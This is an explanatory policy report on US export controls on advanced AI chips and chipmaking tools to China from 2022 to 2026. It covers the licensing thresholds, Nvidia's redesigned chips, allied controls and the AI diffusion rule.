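# US Chip Export Controls on China as Binding AI Governance

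## AI chips, export licences and the question at issue

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to hold a government licence before they sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, or the machines that make them, to buyers in China. Individuals who break these export controls face up to 20 years in prison, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

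Over most of the same period, no federal law set rules for how American companies trained dangerous AI models or what they had to check before releasing them. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). That September, President Trump gathered the heads of the large technology companies to sign a framework for regulating themselves, which Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, also describes as voluntary.

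Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) noted that one of the 11 bills in Congress would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. That same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that the president still opposed regulation. California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress, enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

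For most of these years, a US company could be prosecuted for selling a rack of processors to a Chinese university, but it had no federal safety obligations for a model it trained in the United States on ten thousand of the same processors.

### Chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. A model is a very long list of numbers, and training or using it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Few of these multiplications depend on one another's results, so an AI chip can do thousands at once and finish far sooner than an ordinary processor, which handles only a few tasks at a time.

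AI chips developed from chips made for computer games. Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, began in 1993 as a maker of graphics chips, which also do many small calculations at once, in their case to fill a screen. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia's chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and the company then shifted its investment towards AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The industry still calls these chips graphics processing units, or GPUs. They include Nvidia's H100, which appears often in the history of the controls.

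"Compute" is the amount of calculation available to train or run models. In January 2025 US regulators chose 10²⁶ operations (a one with 26 zeros) as the amount of training above which they would control exports of certain models, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). An H100 can perform at its peak about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If it sustains 40 per cent of that, a single chip would need about 7,900 years to do the work, while 25,000 chips would need a little under four months. A developer that cannot get thousands of chips therefore cannot make up for it by training for longer. It can find more efficient methods, buy a larger number of weaker chips, or rent chips in somebody else's data centre over a network (remote access), and all three complicate any account of the controls.

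Compute also appeals to regulators because of what it is made of. Training data and algorithms copy at almost no cost, but a chip is an object that somebody has to manufacture, pack and ship. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, set out its reason for caring in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Large amounts of computing power, on its account, can train and run models that help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. (That rule says "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier ones said "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term in 2026.)

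Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design the leading chips for sale, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. Each chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. The factories depend on a small group of toolmakers. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, names ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan and the American firms Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. It also names Cymer, an American supplier of the light sources inside the machines that print circuits on silicon.

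A government with influence over a few of these firms can therefore obstruct the whole supply chain. CSIS describes the American controls as moving backwards along it, first cutting off chips, then the software and machinery for designing and making them, then the components needed to build such machinery domestically. The chain could become less concentrated. China has had a national plan since 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Changxin, a Chinese firm working on high-bandwidth memory, could still buy American tools in 2025 because it was not on any US list.

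### How an export licence works

US export controls are much older than AI. Fergusson and colleagues trace them to 1949, when Congress gave the president peacetime control over exports with the Soviet bloc in mind. The present statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Unlike earlier acts, it has no expiry date. BIS implements it through the Export Administration Regulations.

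Under those rules, an exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The exporter identifies the item using the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a number, a technical description and a reason for the control. For AI chips, the description is based on measured performance. Some listed items can be shipped freely to an ally but need an export licence for China. A licence is government permission for a particular shipment or set of shipments. An unlisted item may still need a licence if the buyer is a weapons programme or the use is military.

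The exporter then applies to BIS, which has nine days to decide, ask for more information or refer the application to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and a department that makes no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Disagreements can go through three levels of committee, the highest made up of the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and then to the president. The rules allow 90 days for all the steps before the president, although requests for information pause the count. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS processed applications more slowly in 2025 and early 2026 than before.

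The policy BIS uses to review licence applications matters as much as whether an exporter needs a licence. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to approve it, whereas case-by-case review has no default outcome. A one-line change from the first policy to the second can reopen a market without removing any licence requirement. BIS made such a change for some chips in January 2026.

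BIS can also impose a requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a rule. It did this to Nvidia shortly before the October 2022 controls, privately telling the company that its A100 and H100 chips now needed licences, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* reports that the public learned of this on 1 September and spent several confused weeks waiting for the complete policy.

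Some controls apply to specific customers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a threat, or a potential threat, to US national security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to send them specified items. Most of the listed organisations that matter here are Chinese, and Huawei is the most important. But CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that the 140 organisations BIS added in December 2024 included some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The list's weakness is that it covers only the organisations it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government, and reportedly transferred research teams and technology with it. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

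In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that extended the controls to any company in which listed organisations own half or more. It suspended the rule within two months, during trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice cites a provision of the 2018 act that lets the agency make such changes without first inviting public comment, so BIS can tighten or relax a control very quickly.

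US export controls would achieve little if they stopped at the American border, since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, even if the finished product contains nothing American.

A case BIS settled in June 2026 shows how the rule applies. Two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Bosch produced sensors and automotive software in Germany. Their plants relied on equipment that was a product of American technology or software, and Bosch knew some of the output was going to Huawei or its affiliates. Under a version of the rule that BIS introduced in 2020, those facts together meant that a German company needed an American licence to supply German goods to a Chinese customer. Bosch had not obtained one, and Miller & Chevalier put the civil penalty at about $36 million.

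The same logic applies to AI chips. BIS wrote the 2020 version of the rule to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei with American equipment, and in October 2022 it added a version for advanced computing. Huawei still had some of its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC by ordering through other design firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rule legally covers foreign factories, but its effect depends on the factory knowing who its customer really is.

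### Chronology, October 2022 to December 2026

The dates come mainly from the Congressional Research Service, Miller & Chevalier and ABC News. The day of the second round comes from *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China* (Henshall, 2023).

- 7 October 2022: BIS announces licence requirements for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools going to China.
- January 2023: BIS extends the controls to Macau.
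- 17 October 2023: The Biden administration announces a second, tighter round of controls.
- October 2024: BIS opens a pre-approval scheme to data centres around the world.
- December 2024: BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China.
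- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it is rescinding the AI diffusion rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China.
- 30 September 2025: BIS extends Entity List controls to affiliates of listed organisations.
- November 2025: BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.
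- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.
- 9 November 2026: BIS prolongs the suspension of the affiliates rule.
- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI diffusion rule.
- 3 December 2026: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testifies to a Senate committee about chip smuggling.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes the history of the controls as a long expansion "in fits and starts". That seems fair for the scope of the rules, which by late 2026 covered rented computing as well as shipped chips. It is less clearly true of their severity, since China could by then apply for chips that BIS would have presumptively refused two years earlier.

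### The two questions

The controls were meant to preserve America's technological lead over China, not to address fears that an American laboratory might build something it could not control. Three weeks before they appeared, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Yet the policy placed enforceable duties on some of the richest companies in the world and cost them sales. Advocates of AI safety rules had been trying, mostly without success, to get government to bind companies in this way. Their proposals were vetoed, revoked or passed with only light requirements.

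One question is why the US placed constraints on firms through chip controls while safety rules stalled. Rivalry with China may be only part of the answer. The chip controls also had a permanent statute behind them and an agency with licensing officers already at work. They covered a physical product with few makers, and the buyers who lost most were foreigners who could not vote in the US. Any of these factors might have mattered as much as the fear of China, and it is hard to separate their effects in a single case.

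The other question is which binding rules on AI the case suggests are achievable. A rule is binding here if it places a legal duty on identifiable parties and they are penalised in practice for breaching it. If the controls would not have been possible without the rivalry with China, a rule that slows American developers for safety's sake starts at a disadvantage, because opponents can say it helps China. If the controls were possible mainly because of the existing statute and the narrow supply chain, other rules that share those features may be closer to adoption than the record in Congress suggests, including some that have little to do with China.

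## How the rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 decide what needs a licence

BIS distinguishes AI chips from the processors in phones, cars and games consoles mainly by setting thresholds for figures that a seller can work out from a chip's data sheet. It set the first thresholds in October 2022 and has changed them several times since, partly because Nvidia designed new chips that fell just below them.

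### October 2022: two tests for a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List for high-performance chips going to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds at once.

One threshold was for computing performance. The seller multiplied the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. The entry covered chips that scored 4,800 or more.

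Bit length matters because chips can trade precision for speed. An AI chip can usually do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying the trillions of operations by the bit length gives 4,992 in both cases, whereas counting operations alone would have given the same chip two different scores.

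The other threshold was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips, counting traffic in both directions. The chips in a training run constantly swap results, so a slow connection leaves them idle. The entry applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed rate, so a seller could not avoid it with a software limit that the buyer could switch off.

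BIS evidently based both thresholds on the A100, setting one at the chip's transfer rate of 600 GB/s and the other 4 per cent below its score. The newer H100 easily exceeded both, with a score of about 15,800 and a transfer rate of 900 GB/s. A computer containing even one such chip needed a licence. BIS expected the chip controls to add about 1,600 licence applications a year, most of which would face a presumption of denial.

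The rule also covered some exports from China. If a company headquartered there used certain American software to design an advanced chip, it needed an American licence to send the design to a factory abroad.

### Supercomputers, chip factories and American engineers

In the October 2022 rule, entry 3A090 applied to a chip regardless of how the buyer meant to use it, while other parts depended on what the supplier knew about the use.

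A suppler needed a licence for many kinds of component, including chips below the 3A090 thresholds, if it knew they were going into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system able to perform 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit figure. One commenter on the rule pointed out that an operator could buy a smaller machine and quietly expand it after the supplier had checked.

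China could get round any limit on imported chips by making its own, so the rule also covered chipmaking equipment. A second new entry, 3B090, listed machines for depositing thin films of material on silicon, with much narrower criteria than those for chips. For example, it included certain machines that work below 500°C and can fill a hole with tungsten or cobalt without leaving gaps, provided the hole is less than 40 nanometres wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide.

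BIS supplemented this list with a much broader control based on how an item would be used. A supplier needed a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if it knew the item was for making chips at an advanced factory in China. A factory counted as advanced if it made processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, working memory with features of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS would consider applications case by case for factories owned by companies from the United States or allied countries, and would apply a presumption of denial to the rest.

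The 2018 act lets BIS control what Americans do as well as what they ship. From 12 October 2022, US citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to supply or service equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories, even if the equipment contained nothing American. An American engineer at a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could no longer repair its machines in such a factory without a licence.

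The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised these controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which exempted clerical and administrative work. One commenter feared that engineers would give up their citizenship to stay in China. BIS replied that it "highly discourages" this and warned such people not to assume they could come back.

### The A800 and the H800

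In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia introduced the A800, an A100 with its transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the thresholds for both calculation and transfer rate. The A800 still scored 4,992 for calculation, which was above the threshold, but its transfer rate was now too low. Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. In March 2023 the company made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800, which also transferred 400 GB/s.

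How much time Chinese developers lost depended on how long their chips spent exchanging data. Suppose a training run on A100s takes 100 days, and the chips spend 10 of those days on transfers that cannot overlap with calculation. The transfers would take 15 days on A800s, and the whole run 105. The H800's transfer speed was cut more deeply, from 900 GB/s, so a run with the same split would take about 112 days instead of 100. Engineers can reduce the loss by arranging the work so that chips communicate less.

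Under the original control, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy an A100 but not an H800, even though the H800's calculation score was more than three times the A100's. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips outside that control offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

BIS had limited the control to chips that met both thresholds to keep it narrow. A chip with high calculation speed and poor connections is less useful for training large models, and many such chips have harmless uses. But this meant designers could avoid the control by staying below either threshold, and lowering the transfer rate hurt a chip much less than lowering its calculation speed.

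### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

The October 2023 rule removed the transfer rate test from entry 3A090. BIS announced the removal in its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, and the legal text of the entry confirms it. But in one of its replies to commenters in the same rule, BIS said it was keeping the test.

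BIS also cleaned up the calculation score and renamed it total processing performance, or TPP. Commenters had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". The 2022 notes had also defined bit length by the longest input or output. An A100 commonly multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the products at 32 bits, so a literal reader could have given it 9,984 instead of 4,992. The new formula was:

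TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps (D = A × B + C) the chip can do in a second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length now means the length of the longest input to the multiplication. The A100 does 156 trillion steps a second at 16 bits, so the formula gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Some chips work faster on tables of numbers with many zeros because they can skip the zeros. The formula ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for such tables.

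A limit on TPP alone would also have let a company avoid the rule by splitting one large chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and selling more of them. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only parts made with the more advanced transistor designs. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. Splitting it into three equal chips would reduce the TPP of each to 1,664, but their density would still be 6.04.

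For chips intended for data centres, the rule combined the two measures in two tiers:

- The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. These need a licence, with a presumption of denial for China.
- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A seller could export these to China without a licence if it first notified BIS and the government raised no objection within 25 days.

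If an A100 were divided into three chips, each would fall in the upper tier. Dividing it into four would avoid the controls, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

The table applies the 2022 and 2023 tests to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds and the size of the silicon.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
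|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

"No licence" here means only that entry 3A090 does not require one. Other rules could still require a licence if the buyer was on the Entity List or the supplier knew the chips were for a Chinese supercomputer.

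Gaming chips do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, so BIS treated them separately. It exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. For such chips at or above that threshold, the seller had to notify BIS before shipping to China. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300. Within three months of the rule, Nvidia had a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

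The rule also extended the presumption of denial beyond China and Macau to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo. It required licences, with a presumption of approval, for a further group of countries through which buyers might divert chips, including the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China now needed a licence for these chips, wherever in the world it wanted to install them. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from building data centres abroad and training models there. It did not yet regulate remote access to other companies' data centres, but it asked the public how it might do so.

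### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under the new thresholds, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification. Its TPP is about 2,370, just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2.

The density test favoured large chips, even if much of their silicon was unused. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays below a density of 3.2 only if it occupies at least 750 square millimetres, and standard lithography machines can print a single chip of no more than about 858. Nvidia used the H100's design, at 814 square millimetres, and disabled much of it, but the disabled part still counts as area. A small chip with the cut-down chip's performance and the H100's density would have needed only about 120 square millimetres of silicon, but it would have fallen in the upper tier.

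The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's calculation speed, so a developer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100 in a task limited by calculation speed. This handicaps training much more than the A800's slower connections do.

Running a finished model is often limited by memory speed, because the chip has to read the model's numbers out of memory to produce each new fragment of text. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. In work that depends entirely on memory speed, the H20 could therefore be nearly a fifth faster than the H100, which the rule kept out of China. The H20 also had the H100's full transfer rate of 900 GB/s, which no longer affected whether a chip needed a licence.

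BIS's 2023 thresholds suited its main concern, training, reasonably well, but they did not cover memory. This omission mattered more as developers began to use more of their compute to run models, including models that produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. Nvidia had designed the H20 around the 2023 rule, and BIS did not require a licence for it until April 2025, 18 months after that rule.

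### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in the October 2022 rule that the controls were unilateral. This mattered less for chips, whose leading designers were American, than for chipmaking tools, where it was a serious problem. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had to stop many sales to advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell machines that fell outside American jurisdiction, provided no Americans took part. One commenter warned that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it alienated its allies by acting alone.

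Countries usually align export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that agrees on lists of sensitive goods. BIS said in 2023 that it would submit its new entries to the group. But the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreement was unlikely after the invasion of Ukraine. The Biden administration negotiated directly with the two governments that mattered most.

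Under American pressure, the Netherlands had since 2019 withheld an export licence for ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, keeping them out of China. The new question was about the previous generation, which prints with deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. Those machines can still make advanced chips if a factory repeats the process several times.

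The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. In March, Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and these took effect in July. The Dutch licence requirement for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines took effect in September. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules named China, but Japan gave easier treatment to 42 countries and territories that did not include it. Neither government copied the American restriction on what US citizens could do.

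American and Dutch controls still did not fully match. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to more types of tool in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It also claimed jurisdiction over some older ASML machines going to advanced Chinese factories if they had any American content at all. The Netherlands took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024. This suggests that the Dutch government accepted much of the American policy but wanted to make the licensing decisions itself.

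### December 2024: memory, tools and listed factories

By late 2024 the numerical limits on finished chips were stricter, but Chinese companies, above all Huawei, were designing their own AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued on 2 December, focused on what those companies would need to manufacture their designs. It created eight new entries on the control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

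High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the most important addition for AI chips. The rule again used a density, calculated here as the memory's speed in GB/s divided by its area in square millimetres. A stack needs a licence if its density exceeds 2. A standard stack of HBM3, the type of memory on the H100 and H20, has a density of roughly 7, and every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit.

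The control applied to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer had packaged the memory with a processor, the need for a licence depended on the processor's own specifications. Nvidia could therefore continue to ship H20s to China with six stacks of fast memory, while a Chinese chipmaker could not buy the same stacks for its own processors. BIS was trying to limit China's production of AI chips more tightly than its purchases of weaker American ones.

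The package also covered 24 more types of chipmaking tool and three types of software (Morgan Lewis, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). It added the 140 organisations to the Entity List and marked nine of them, along with seven organisations already listed, for special restrictions on foreign-made goods.

Two new foreign direct product rules extended the tool controls abroad. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that one applied to foreign-made tools going to China and other embargoed countries, and the other to goods going to the specially marked organisations. The first could apply to a foreign tool because it contained a single chip made with American technology, and almost any modern machine contains such a chip.

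BIS then exempted exports from about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. Governments whose own controls satisfied the United States could license their own companies, while companies elsewhere had to apply to BIS. This gave other governments a practical reason to adopt similar rules, but it also reminded the exempt countries that Washington could withdraw the exemption.

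### January 2025: what a foundry must presume

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It has difficulty applying a rule based on TPP because it works from a layout and may not know how fast the finished chip will run or who will use it.

In October 2023 BIS gave foundries guidance on how to recognise a suspicious order. If a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors for use with high-bandwidth memory, the chip was highly likely to need a licence. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors. But the guidance helped little if the customer hid its connections, as the companies that ordered chips from TSMC for Huawei had done.

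The central provision of the January 2025 rule reversed the earlier default. It requires foundries and chip-packaging companies to presume that any processor of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer belongs in the upper tier of 3A090 and is meant for a data centre. Unless the foundry can overcome that presumption, it must treat the chip as needing a licence. In its official summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule as a response to public requests for help with due diligence.

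There were several ways to overcome it. The designer could be on BIS's list of approved companies or have authorised status, which depended mostly on where it was based. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit would rise somewhat in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The processor in a high-end phone has about 20 billion transistors, so most ordinary products could pass.

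Transistor count is a cruder guide to AI performance than TPP, but the foundry, which bears the duty under the BIS rule, can estimate it from the size of the chip and the manufacturing process. A customer can lie about its plans more easily than about the size of the chip it has ordered. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways some designers without approved or authorised status can overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

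### Arguments about fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold lets a company know its obligations before it has a customer. The 2022 and 2023 rules both define a chip's speed as the highest figure its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so a seller can usually classify a product in an afternoon. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason not to understate that figure. Prosecutors can prove a chip's total processing performance (TPP) more easily than they can prove what an exporter believed about its use.

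In its 2023 replies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave another reason for not relying on the buyer's purpose. It argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to share technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, makes it hard for exporters to identify purely civilian sales. If that is right, a rule that asked only about military use would miss many sales with a military use. A rule based on the chip itself avoids this problem but also blocks many harmless sales.

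Critics can point out that each time BIS published a threshold, Nvidia had a product below it within months (the A800, the H800, the RTX 4090 D and the H20). This was lawful, and to be expected from a company with a large market at stake. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day", but Nvidia sold the H20 throughout 2024.

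But designing a chip to stay under a limit is also a form of compliance, and the limit still works if the buyer loses capability that the regulator wants to restrict. The A800 gave up a third of its transfer rate but lost little of its value for training, so the 2022 limit achieved little against it. The H20 gave up 85 per cent of the H100's calculation speed, which was a real constraint on training but hardly any constraint on running models where memory was the bottleneck. The objection is therefore stronger against a badly chosen limit than against a well-chosen one.

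The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tended to respond to gaps in its rules by measuring more things. It added silicon area in 2023 and memory density in 2024. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the licensing policy for the H200 and similar chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. That rule also requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the specifications before export, so BIS no longer relies only on the manufacturer's stated specifications for these sales. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies TPP to whole data centres, with a limit of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. This addresses an old weakness of the chip entry, which measures each chip separately regardless of how many a customer has.

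Each extra measure makes the rules harder to follow. The 2022 controls drew 43 relevant comments on 78 topics. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could understand the controls, and expected smaller firms either to break them unknowingly or to refuse legitimate business to be safe. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the chip calculation. It argued elsewhere in its replies that a focused control is bound to be more complex than a broad one, such as a ban on selling to an entire country. That seems right, so BIS cannot fully satisfy both the exporters who want simpler rules and those who want narrower ones.

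The rules still require judgement, even with numerical thresholds. The need for a licence can depend on whether a company has "designed or marketed" a chip for data centres, and Nvidia has sold versions of the same silicon as both gaming cards and data-centre products. BIS also had to explain that a DNA sequencing machine does not count as a general-purpose computer just because it contains a powerful chip.

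Thresholds also become outdated as chips improve. An ordinary gaming card may in time outperform the chips BIS was worried about in 2022, and BIS gave this as its reason for exempting chips not meant for data centres. For data-centre chips, a fixed threshold may suit the policy, because the gap between what China can freely buy and what American developers use grows as American chips improve. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a TPP of about 36,000, or 15 times the 2,400 threshold. An exporter would call the same threshold out of date. The 2018 act requires BIS to review how its controls affect American technological leadership, and BIS has promised to reconsider the thresholds regularly.

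The main alternative to published thresholds is discretion, as when BIS sends a letter telling a single company that it needs a licence. For shipments to a supercomputer or chip factory, the 2022 rule lets BIS give this notice orally at first. A letter can cover a product that meets the published numbers but defeats their purpose, and BIS used one against the H20 in 2025. But a company may spend a year developing a chip that satisfies every published test and then suddenly lose the market. Other firms may not learn the new standard until someone discloses it.

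BIS has used published numbers for most cases and letters for the exceptions. Although it can change rules without first inviting comments, it took a year to correct the 2022 transfer-rate test and 18 months to act on the H20. A legislature that writes a compute threshold for AI models into a statute would probably take longer to correct a mistake, unless it also lets an agency change the number.

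## The AI diffusion rule and its rescission

Until January 2025, a chip in the upper tier of entry 3A090 needed a licence if it was going to one of about 45 countries, including China and most of the Middle East, or to a Chinese company anywhere. A Polish or Brazilian company could buy any number without a licence. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration replaced this with a worldwide licensing system that became known as the AI diffusion rule. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not remove the text from the regulations until November 2026. In the intervening 18 months, companies, officials and lawyers disagreed about what the law required.

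### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export upper-tier chips to any country. BIS had based its earlier controls on the view that even a few such chips could help the armed forces of China and similar countries. The new rule focused on large quantities of chips. BIS wanted to keep the largest clusters, which could train the most advanced models, in places where it thought theft and resale were unlikely, so the requirements for buyers depended on where they were based.

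The rule largely exempted eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company headquartered and located in one of them could buy chips without a licence if it certified that it would not pass them on to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.

Nothing changed for China, Macau and the 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, where applicants still faced a presumption of denial.

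The rest of the world fell into a middle group, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The group included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. Buyers in the group could obtain chips in three ways.

A buyer with a small order needed no licence, only a certificate that it had not exceeded an annual limit. For larger orders, the seller applied for a licence, with a presumption of approval until the country reached a national cap on total processing performance (TPP), after which BIS would refuse. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027 and was the same for India as for Malta, although BIS could double it for a government that gave security assurances. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put the basic cap at roughly 50,000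 high-end chips, which fits the H100's TPP of about 15,800.

The third way was for a data-centre operator to apply for approved status. Chips sold to approved operators did not count towards the national cap.

| Route for buyers in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
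| The same, with government assurances | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

If each H100 sustains 40 per cent of its peak speed, 1,700 of them, the small-order limit, would need more than four and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold BIS used for the most advanced models. A country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s in one data centre could have trained a model at that threshold in about two months. BIS was counting on the frontier to move past it, since leading developers were increasing the scale of their training several times over each year.

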